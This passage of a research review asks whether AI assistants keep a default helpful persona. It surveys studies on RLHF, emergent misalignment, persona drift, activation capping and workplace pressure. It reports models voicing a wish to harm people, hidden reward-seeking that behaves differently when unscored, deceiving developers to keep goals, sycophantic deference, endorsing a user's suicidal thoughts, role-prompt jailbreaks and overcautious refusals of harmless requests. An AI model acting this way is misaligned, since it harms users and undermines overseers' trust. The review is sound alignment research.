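Here β again measures how hard training pushes towards reward. Suppose the odds before RLHF are 99 to 1 in favour of the rival, β is 10, and the helpful character's answers score one point higher, which means about 73% of raters would prefer them. Training multiplies the helpful character's odds by about 22,000, so it is then favoured by about 222 to 1. If each message doubled the rival's odds, the rival would take the lead after eight messages. So a character that the earlier model rarely produced can become a strong default,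 and a user can still displace it in one conversation.

The combined equation also shows how a return to helpfulness could happen. RLHF applies the reward separately to each prompt, and the gap can differ between prompts. If a developer trained on many tense or contradictory conversations, and raters felt most strongly about helpfulness in those, the reward term would be largest there and helpfulness would rise with pressure. If the gap is the same for every prompt, training adds only starting weight. Which case applies to a given assistant depends on its training prompts, which companies seldom publish.

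### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

The equation assumes that training only reweights characters the model could already simulate. Hubinger and colleagues call a version of this assumption the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. A base model can continue many kinds of text, and a prompt conditions it by narrowing the possibilities. On this hypothesis, RLHF also conditions the model, but through training. The resulting assistant still predicts text, but now the kind that would earn a high reward. If raters reward helpfulness, the assistant predicts what a helpful speaker would write, even before the user types anything.

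Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and describe two ways it could fail. First, a base model needs some machinery for planning because it has to predict people who plan. Training might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the simulated character. Second, the right helpful character might be more complicated to describe than an agent with a simple goal that works out what earns reward and supplies it. In either case, the model could look helpful throughout training without simulating a helpful character, and a model that seeks reward may act differently once it infers that nobody is scoring it.

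The hypothesis could also be true without giving developers the character they wanted. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a helpfulness reward might condition the model on "This is a very helpful AI" or on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". The reward cannot distinguish these characters because both earn it. They would also behave identically on neutral prompts, which is another reason why a high rate of helpful answers is weak evidence of what produces them.

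One known effect of RLHF doesn't fit the theory. Models trained this way often settle on one kind of rewarded answer and stop producing others that would have scored just as well, whereas a Bayesian update would keep equally good answers in their original proportions. Hubinger and colleagues take this as a hint that RLHF may change models in other ways the Bayesian theory doesn't account for.

### The persona selection model

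Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, make the fullest recent case for a default character in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, users mostly interact with this character, and its traits explain most of what an AI assistant does. They say that the idea is not new and that they aim to name it and gather the evidence.

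The most striking evidence for the persona selection model is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to slip security holes into code without telling the user can make it express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The persona selection model's explanation is that training raises the probability that the Assistant is the sort of character who would write such code, and a malicious character is a good candidate. This predicts that the effect should not appear if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice. When researchers trained on the same code with such requests added, the broad misalignment did not appear.

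Other evidence comes from models' internal features. After post-training, models still use the features that represented human and fictional characters during pretraining, and one study found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Some features respond to people being sycophantic or secretive in ordinary text, and artificially strengthening one of these makes the Assistant show the same trait. These results are what one would expect if post-training selects from characters the model can already represent.

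The default also depends heavily on the setting. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file instead of writing a poem. In their experience, post-trained models generally behave much like base models outside the chat format. The format is therefore strong evidence in its own right, and a "neutral" chat prompt is not neutral in the sense of the mixture equation. Measurements of a helpful default in chat combine the starting weight with the effect of the format.

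The other observation suggests the opposite. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks it got, and ended the message just before the result. One was a task that Claude usually prefers, and the other was a harmful task that it usually avoids. Asked to continue the user's message, the model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 25 pairs of tasks, with each task assigned to heads in turn, while the base model typically gave each side of the coin about 50%. Since a fair coin flip does not depend on the Assistant's preferences, some of those preferences evidently influenced text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The finished model therefore cannot be a pure predictor that only switches characters.

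Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. Goal-directed behaviour might also arise outside the assistant character, such as in a mechanism that switches between characters to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that aim. They expect longer post-training to give such mechanisms more opportunity to develop. They had not noticed their account becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition.

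A more basic weakness is that the persona selection model is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues credit the character when an assistant behaves in a human-like way. When it behaves strangely, for example by denying and then affirming that 3 + 5 = 8, they suggest that the underlying model is portraying the character badly. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they cover nearly every outcome.

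The persona selection model also supports a weaker claim than the helpfulness prior. Under this model, assistants have a default character, and helpfulness is one trait of that character, which further training can change. In the insecure-code experiments, for example, the language model still answers as the Assistant in the usual chat format, but the Assistant is no longer benign.

A post titled *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* quotes the philosophers Beckman and Butlin, who come closer to the starting-weight reading. They write that RLHF leaves the repertoire of characters in place and shifts weight towards the assistant, which becomes a "privileged persona". The post objects that post-training usually trains only the Assistant's side of the conversation, and often selects outputs for success at a task instead of their likelihood as text. With enough such training, the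 Assistant might stop being one character among many and become something closer to the model itself. The mixture equation would then overstate how easily evidence in the context could make a rival character take over.

### What pretraining contributes

If post-training selects from characters the base model already has, the content of the pretraining text should matter. Tice and colleagues tested this. They define a base model's alignment prior as how likely it is to behave well or badly when told to play a given character, such as an AI assistant. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter base model that differed in what their training text contained about AI. For two versions, they added millions of synthetic documents about AIs behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations, equal to about 1% of the training text.

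Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as deceiving a developer to preserve the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for the second set. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Situations not covered |
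|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the best evidence here, because the model had not been trained on any documents written for those questions. It shows that training a base model on text about well-behaved AIs can change what it does when it takes the role of an AI.

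Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, and a difference that began in pretraining remained. On the first set of questions, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AIs.

It did not survive in the simple way the combined equation suggests, though. If identical post-training multiplied every model's odds by the same factor, the models should have stayed in roughly the same order. But the model trained on text about misaligned AIs was the worst of the four before post-training and ended up better than the ordinary one, so post-training seems to do more than add a constant to the log odds. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

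The experiment has clear limits as evidence about current assistants. The models were small, each ran only once, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with harmful requests and toxicity, while the test was about deception and power-seeking, so post-training had little chance to close the gap. The questions measured whether a model would choose a misaligned action, not whether it would help a user.

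### An assistant feature that fine-tuning weakens

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) looks for the default character inside a model. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a narrow topic, which made the model malicious on unrelated topics, then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. Earlier work had examined the features that became stronger, several of which represented malicious characters, so this study examined the 1,000 that had weakened most.

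The feature that weakened most appears to represent the assistant. In chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in web text it responds to instructional writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. When OpenAI artificially strengthened the feature in the misaligned models, the rate of misaligned answers fell below 1% in every model, and the rate of incoherent answers stayed below 1%. No other feature restored good behaviour as effectively.

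Many of the features that restored good behaviour when OpenAI pushed them up had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when pushed down in the original model. Pushing down the assistant feature mainly made the model's answers more whimsical and abstract. OpenAI concludes that such features protect against misalignment, while the features for malicious characters produce it. This fits a mixture in which weight moves from one character to another, since the weight the Assistant loses need not go to a malicious character. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one.

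This is the best evidence so far that a helpful default has a specific basis inside a model and can survive training that hides it. But the misaligned models stayed misaligned until a researcher intervened, so it does not show that the default returns by itself.

Training a model harder for helpfulness did not prevent broad misalignment either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the study that preceded OpenAI's post, repeated the fine-tuning on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained never to refuse a request. Before the fine-tuning, this version scored 7% on the misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on incorrect data, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version.

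*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also separates helpfulness from good character. It describes models trained with 5% of their reinforcement learning data devoted to conversations that test beneficial traits. Rewarding those traits improved scores on alignment tests that the training had not covered, and OpenAI reports that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. A control model trained with the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness and instruction-following, did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of the representative tests of alignment, health and mental health. A model that fell back on this kind of helpfulness would therefore do what users ask, which might not be good for them.

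### What comes back after further training

Other work suggests that when a post-trained model reverts to earlier behaviour, that behaviour comes from the base model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this effect elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They compare pretraining and post-training to two springs in series, where a spring is stiffer the more data it represents. The same force stretches the weaker spring further. If a model was trained on a thousand times more text in pretraining than in post-training, a small amount of new training should disturb what it learned in post-training about a thousand times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

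The elasticity theorem is derived from the link between prediction and compression: a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once. Real training happens in sequence, with post-training last, so the theorem gives a reason to expect elasticity but does not prove that it occurs in practice.

In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (positive film reviews or safe answers), and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Copies trained on more good examples had better scores before the second stage, but their scores then fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues read as the models returning to their pretrained behaviour and staying there.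 The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. The new examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, so a falling score may mean that the model learned them, and a plateau may mean that it had little left to learn. A model that starts further from the new examples should also change faster at first. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links reversion to examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would predict. But none of this explains why the copies with the most good training ended up with the lowest scores, which remains the strongest evidence for elasticity.

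In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during SFT, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, so they conclude that undoing post-training is easier than continuing it. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The outputs of earlier copies may also have been more predictable, which would lower the loss regardless of the direction of training.

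Elasticity doesn't contradict the helpfulness prior, because Ji and colleagues changed the model's weights, whereas the helpfulness prior concerns how a model with fixed weights responds to changes in context. But context can also bring out the base model. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked an assistant to repeat a single word many times, and its output eventually broke down into text resembling its pretraining data. A helpful assistant would have kept repeating the word or stopped, but in a context this unlike ordinary conversation, the model fell back on raw text prediction.

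It is also unclear how general elasticity is. Ji and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, post-trained with SFT alone. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to train tool-using agents first for safety and then for helpfulness. The safety training persisted, unlike in earlier studies. Training for helpfulness is a milder test than training on deliberately unsafe answers, but much closer to what developers do when they update an assistant.

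## Long conversations and assigned roles

A long conversation can test a model's default behaviour without changing its weights. Two experiments from 2026 did this, with results that seem to conflict. In the first, models told to play a sarcastic or cold adviser gradually returned towards their usual manner over 100 turns. In the second, models that started as the ordinary Assistant drifted away from it within 15 turns when the user talked about personal distress or machine consciousness. The first experiment pushed models away from their default by assigning a role that contradicted it, and the second did so through the topic of conversation.

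### A hundred turns in a role

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, had DeepSeek-V3 write the user's side of 100 conversations, each 100 messages long. The conversations were divided equally among entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. The researchers then sent the same messages to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions. In one, the model had no assigned role. In the other two, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told it to act as either a mocking, cynical consultant or a cold, machine-like one. DeepSeek-V3 also scored the 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 for harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness, empathic language and human-likeness.

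The researchers measured distance from the default by comparing a model's replies to the same message with and without a role. If a model scored 6 for inappropriateness in the sarcastic role and 2 without a role, the distance at that turn was 4. They averaged the distances on harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for the sarcastic role, and on empathic language and human-likeness for the cold role. A shrinking distance means the model's replies in the role are becoming more like its replies without one.

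| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

The sarcastic role lost about 60% of its distance from the default in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, but only 4% in Gemini. The cold role lost 15 to 28% in all three models. Drift towards the default is therefore common in these models, but its size depends heavily on the model and the role, and no role disappeared completely.

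Some of the convergence came from the default, the version without a role, which also changed during the conversations. In DeepSeek's cold role, the scores for empathy and human-likeness each rose by 0.82 over 100 turns, while the distance from the default fell by 1.15, so the default must have become about 0.33 less warm. The same calculation for the other two models suggests that changes in the default account for roughly 30 to 40% of the cold role's convergence. For the sarcastic role in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, nearly all the convergence came from the role.

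### Where the pull is strongest

The slide also depended on the subject. The table gives the estimated fall in distance over 100 turns, averaged over the three models.

| Subject | Sarcastic role | Cold role |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| Finance | 2.45 | 0.61 |
| Medicine | 1.96 | 0.92 |
| Mental health | 1.61 | 1.29 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives smaller ones, which don't match the results for the individual models, but both sets show a stronger pull towards the default in the three high-stakes subjects taken together. Reani and colleagues suggest that this pull is strongest where developers may see the most risk.

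This is the most direct support for a default that surfaces under pressure, but stakes alone don't explain the pattern. The cold role faded no faster in finance than in entertainment. Sarcasm faded faster in finance than in mental health, where mocking the user would seem most dangerous. A simpler explanation for the cold role's rapid change in mental health could be that models usually respond to distress with sympathy, so the role probably starts further from the default there and can move further back toward it.

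The procedure also leaves some doubt about the result. The researchers showed the judge human-rated examples from the same role, subject and stage of the conversation. If the late sarcastic examples were mild, they could have lowered the judge's scores for other late replies. A sliding window also removed older messages from the models' context. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole result, because Gemini's sarcasm barely faded under the same procedure.

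### Manners, warmth and caution

In this experiment, civility returned in the sarcastic role and warmth returned in the cold one. Both role prompts asked for sound, useful advice from the start, and the judge didn't score how useful the advice was, so the experiment is stronger evidence for a default style than for a default helpfulness. Some users would find the answers less helpful after the change, such as a doctor who asked for impersonal answers and received sympathy.

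The experiment also doesn't show caution returning. In a separate test, the researchers sent each model the same mental-health message 100 times, with a prompt assigning it a psychologically harmful role. Every attempt with DeepSeek ended in a block or an error, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the role every time, and Gemini complied every time. These were first replies, so they can't show a model becoming cautious again after an earlier lapse. Gemini's compliance, together with its persistent sarcasm, suggests that it simply gives system prompts more weight.

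*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on caution. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. In one set of conversations the user interviewed the character, and in the other the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers branched off and gave the model standard test questions. They ran the same tests on models without a role.

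The models drifted out of character in both sets, and did so faster when the user made ordinary requests. They also began to refuse harmful requests about as often as they did without a role. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused to answer it after 102 rounds. In the interviews, models also refused more harmless requests as the conversation went on, so some of the increase in refusals was overcautious.

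Playing a character initially made answers to general questions worse. Over the interviews, the answers gradually became as good as those of the model without a role. In the task conversations, answer quality rose at first and then declined, with or without a role. Larger models stayed in character better, though none did so completely.

### A direction from the Assistant to other characters

Lu and colleagues looked for the default inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and jesters, and extracted a direction in four steps:

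1. They wrote five system prompts for each character and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. They also collected answers from the model acting as itself.
2. A judge model removed the answers that didn't express the character.
3. For each character, they averaged the model's internal activity over the tokens of the remaining answers. They did the same for the default Assistant.
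4. They subtracted the average of all the fully played characters from the Assistant's average. The result is the Assistant Axis.

Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so the fourth step alone is weak evidence. A separate analysis, which found the direction along which the characters differ most, gives stronger evidence. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and similar roles. The default Assistant was almost at the evaluator end, and the direction closely resembled the Assistant Axis. On the other main directions of variation, the Assistant was somewhere in the middle.

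When the researchers pushed the models' activity along the axis, away from the Assistant, the models took on assigned roles more fully. When told to be an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing the models' activity towards the Assistant made them less likely to comply with harmful requests made through a role.

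The researchers ran two tests for the axis in base models. In the first, they fed the base version of Gemma the answers that the post-trained version had written and repeated the analysis. The leading direction was nearly the same as in the post-trained version (cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical). This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it reads them, but not that it would write like the Assistant by default.

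The second test took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B and pushed the base models along it. Given the opening "My job is to", the base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. Pretraining evidently produces a direction that links several kinds of helpful person, and post-training moves the model near one end of it. Neither test included an SFT checkpoint, so they don't show whether SFT or preference training causes that move.

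### Drift away from the Assistant

To see whether models stay at that end, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the tested models, which had no system prompt. During coding and writing help, the tested models' activity stayed in the Assistant's usual range. It moved well outside that range in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

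The user's latest message predicted much of the variation in a model's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away. The latest message also reflects what came before it, so earlier turns may matter more than these figures suggest.

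Distance from the Assistant is a risk factor for harmful behaviour. When the researchers gave Qwen a role and then made a harmful request, answers that started further from the Assistant were more often harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and Qwen complied more often as the demon. In longer simulated conversations, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about a conscious AI, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Both models stayed agreeable, in that they followed the user's lead, but they lost the judgement that makes an assistant useful.

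Practical work can shift a model away from its default assistant manner. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) put text from a long, real coding session before short personal questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh conversation, a model might deny having preferences, but after the session it might pick Python. In 17 of 23 models, the session lowered the score for an assistant-like manner by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with filler text of the same length. The drop often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily.

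These models were no less helpful at their work. They used tools more accurately with the real session in context, and Ding and colleagues attribute this to the task information it contained. Their measure mostly records whether a model talks about itself in the cautious way that developers train, so a model can score low and still assist well. They also found that one short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested, although control reminders suggested that any similar interruption might do so.

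### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the model's position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum position along it. The product h · v is the current position. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 units along the axis. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The researchers applied the rule at every token, in eight neighbouring layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama.

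The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that used a role to elicit harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

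Capping is far from a complete defence, since a 60% cut from those starting rates would still let about 26 to 35% of attempts succeed. The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the layers and the minimum. But when they replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen stopped encouraging the delusions and Llama recognised the user's distress.

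The minimum doesn't transfer between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen in 31 languages. Their English axis closely matched the published one (similarity 0.96), but the other axes' similarity to it ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's default lay below the English minimum. Capping at that minimum would alter even normal replies in those languages, so a developer would need to set a separate minimum for each one.

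Other developers try to strengthen the default during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection used reinforcement learning to strengthen its model's identity as a helpful assistant, including on prompts designed to change it. In the mixture model, such training would raise the Assistant's starting weight, which would delay a change of character but not rule it out.

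### Can both results be right?

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen moved away from the Assistant and then back towards it, depending on what the user asked. The user first told it to play a broker who helps people trade on inside information, and its position on the scale fell far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background kept it low, but ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, raised it again. After enough of these, the position returned to the Assistant's usual range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

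The experiments also measure different things, and in conversations about mental health the measures could conflict. Reani and colleagues count a cold adviser's growing warmth as a return to the default. On the Assistant Axis, a model that becomes an intimate confidant has moved away from the Assistant. Reani and colleagues' comparison model had been through the same long conversation about distress, so it may have drifted too. A reply could therefore move closer to the comparison model and further from the Assistant at the same time. Sarcasm is less ambiguous because it was among the traits least like Llama's default, so a model that becomes less sarcastic has probably moved towards the Assistant.

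The distinction between weak and strong context explains most of the remaining behaviour. A role prompt is strong evidence for another character at the first turn, but after dozens of requests for advice it is a small and distant part of the conversation. In therapy-like chats, every message adds new evidence against the ordinary Assistant. If old instructions lose force, a model that starts with a heavy weight on the Assistant should return to it in the long role-prompted conversation and leave it in the therapy-like chats.

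That loss may come from how language models divide attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. According to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), if attention is spread evenly, the prompt's share is inversely proportional to the length of the text. A 500-token role prompt would have half of the attention when the text reaches 1,000 tokens and 1% when it reaches 50,000. Real attention is uneven and, according to the paper, an unreliable measure of how much information reaches the output.

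The clearest evidence on weak context comes from an accidental failure in a personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, which suddenly began to treat Paul as somebody else (Fraile Navarro, 2026, *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*). The software had supplied the role prompt only at the start of the session. The agent never failed in 46 tests with the prompt present at every turn. When the prompt was missing and the agent had just handled routine automated checks, it showed signs of failure in 37 of 40 sessions.

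One automated check was enough to disrupt the agent's role as Paul, and 15 checks disrupted it no further. After a conversation rich in details about Paul, the agent kept the role in all 20 tests even without the prompt. Restoring the prompt also made the agent resume the role. These results fit a default identity that takes over when other evidence is weak, and they show no sign that it pulls against strong evidence. Training may not be the only source of this default, because the remaining system prompt belonged to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and could itself have suggested the identity "Claude".

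Repeating the role prompt doesn't always stop the drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD for 28 turns. Repeating the full role description reduced the drift by 35 to 38%. The remaining drift could mean that something besides a fading prompt pulls the model back, but each repetition applied only to the next reply, so most replies came without one. Instructions about the specific behaviours that had faded reduced the drift by 87%. These came from a second model that had access to the scores, which probably helped it target what the judges measured.

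In the mixture model, dozens of sarcastic replies should make the next one more likely to be sarcastic, but Reani and colleagues found the opposite in two language models. This also complicates the explanation from weak context. The effect might come from the separate pull towards the default that the return reading predicts.

Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek wrote the user's messages in advance, so the user never reacted to the mockery. A user who keeps asking polite questions after 50 insults behaves as if the adviser had been polite, which could make a model that predicts text more likely to produce polite replies. A real user would react less to a cold adviser, so the missing reactions would matter less for that role. This is consistent with the results for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, in which the cold role faded less.

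An experiment to settle the question would test copies of one open model in conversations with simulated users who respond to what it says. Some copies would start as the ordinary Assistant and others in a sarcastic or cold role, with the role prompt repeated before every reply. The researchers would first measure how far each kind of message, by itself, moves the model towards the role or the Assistant, then build conversations from messages that favour neither. They would run each conversation in two versions that differ only in the stakes. For example, the user might ask about investing £50 in one version and a family's entire savings in the other.

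If the roles still faded, and faded faster at high stakes, the model would have a tendency to return to its default that fading instructions and message content don't explain. If the roles held, those two factors would be enough to explain both of the original results. Running the same transcripts through the base model would show whether the drift requires post-training. The researchers should also score usefulness, warmth, refusals and position on the axis separately, because a polite reply can still give poor advice.

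## Pressure from superiors, clients and graders

An assistant at work often serves several people who want different things. A manager may want a target met while a customer wants an exception that company rules forbid. On the return reading of the helpfulness prior, such conflicts should make a model more helpful. This section covers pressure from people with authority or a stake in the outcome, from rules that block a goal, and from the systems that score a model's answers.

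### The same dilemmas for people and models

Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) gave people and language models the same workplace dilemmas in *GAIN*. Each states a business goal, a company norm and a situation in which the two conflict. In one, the company's norm is never to build custom features, but a large customer about to cancel offers to stay if it builds one. The person or model can follow the norm, break it, or refer the decision to a superior.

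The researchers produced 200 of these situations with Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked them by hand. They cover hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. Each situation has five more versions, each adding one reason to break the norm: doing so would serve the company's strategy, refusing would be risky, loyalty to the customer calls for it, a superior has privately approved it, or the employee would earn a bonus or promotion.

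Seven crowdworkers with work experience judged each version. They agreed only slightly more than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11), so the researchers treat no answer as correct and compare how often people and models chose each option.

Without added pressure, people followed the norm 71.8% of the time and broke it 10.9% of the time. Under pressure, they followed it only 42 to 52% of the time. They broke it most often, in 33.4% of cases, when a superior or the office culture seemed to approve. GPT-5 mostly responded to pressure by referring cases upward, which it did 31.3% of the time without pressure and 54 to 72% of the time with it.

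People and models differed most when personal gain was at stake. The prospect of a bonus or promotion nearly doubled the rate at which people broke the norm, to 20.1%. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-20b broke it in 0.6 to 4.0% of those cases.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke the norm in 68 to 76% of cases even without added pressure. But for the same cases, the table gives Qwen-3 and Phi-4 scores of 0.85 to 0.97 for similarity to people's choices, where 1 means identical. A model that broke the norm 68% of the time could score about 0.73 at most, so the text and table can't both be right about these two models, though Gemma's scores do fit the text.

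Kawarada and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages self-serving behaviour, but they included no base models, so they couldn't test this. A bonus also may not tempt a model that can't spend it, although the crowdworkers' bonuses were imaginary too and people still gave in to them. GPT-5's caution is also hard to classify as helpful or unhelpful. Referring a case to a manager protects the company from an unauthorised exception, but it makes the customer wait and gives the manager more work.

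### Who can move an auditor's estimate

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) varied who applied the pressure. Eight models, in 12 configurations that differed partly in how much they reasoned, played a senior associate at an audit firm. Each had to estimate how large a reserve the firm's client, a fictional manufacturer, should hold against losses such as unpaid bills. A smaller reserve makes the client's profits look better. In one case the client had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 to 2.0 million.

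After the model gave its estimate, it received a message that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low, with no argument or new evidence. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The table shows the average change in the estimate, as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's. The first number in each cell is the change after "too high", which pushes towards the client's figure, and the second is the change after "too low".

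| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 / +16 | 0 / +7 | 0 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
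| Gemma 4 31B | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −41 / +33 | −30 / +25 | −49 / +41 | −6 / +9 |

The GPT-6 and Claude models ran at low reasoning effort here, Gemma ran without reasoning, and Qwen ran with reasoning. Qwen's row is the least reliable, because its estimates shifted by about 15 points even after a neutral request to confirm or revise them.

The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost entirely towards a larger, more cautious reserve, usually returning to about the audit team's original figure. They had departed from that figure mainly when the client supplied supporting documents, so they were often reversing an evidence-based change in response to a colleague's unsupported opinion. Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and Qwen moved in whichever direction the partner pushed.

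No GPT-6 model lowered its estimate even once when the CFO called it too high, and neither did Opus or Sonnet, although sycophancy would lead a model to give way to anyone who disagrees with it. The results also differ from those of the classic experiments on human auditors, who gave in to superiors who wanted them to approve misstated accounts and made limited concessions to clients, but were not significantly influenced by their peers' views. In Wang's experiment, the fellow associate's view changed at least some estimates in 11 of the 12 settings.

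Under auditing standards, a client's opinion is not evidence, which explains why the models resisted the client. An outside reviewer's unsupported opinion carries no more weight under those standards, yet the reviewer moved the models at least as much as the fellow associate did. Wang included the reviewer to test whether models defer to members of their own firm or to anyone without a stake in the result, and found the latter.

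In some messages, the partner also mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion, or the CFO mentioned that the company would be hiring and admired the model's work. Compared with irrelevant small talk of the same length, these career hints reduced movement in the pushed direction by 5.8 points. They also raised the share of cases the model escalated by 41 percentage points and the share in which it named a threat to independence by 59 percentage points. Opus named the CFO's hint as a threat every time but never named the partner's. Similarly, professional rules list a job with a client as a threat to independence, but not a promotion within the firm.

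Movement may have fallen partly in response to praise, because both hints flatter the model, and an early version of the small talk that implied approval also made models harder to move. Praise is a harder explanation to apply to the rise in escalation. The models evidently recognised the temptation, so it is less likely that those in GAIN resisted personal gain only because a bonus meant nothing to them.

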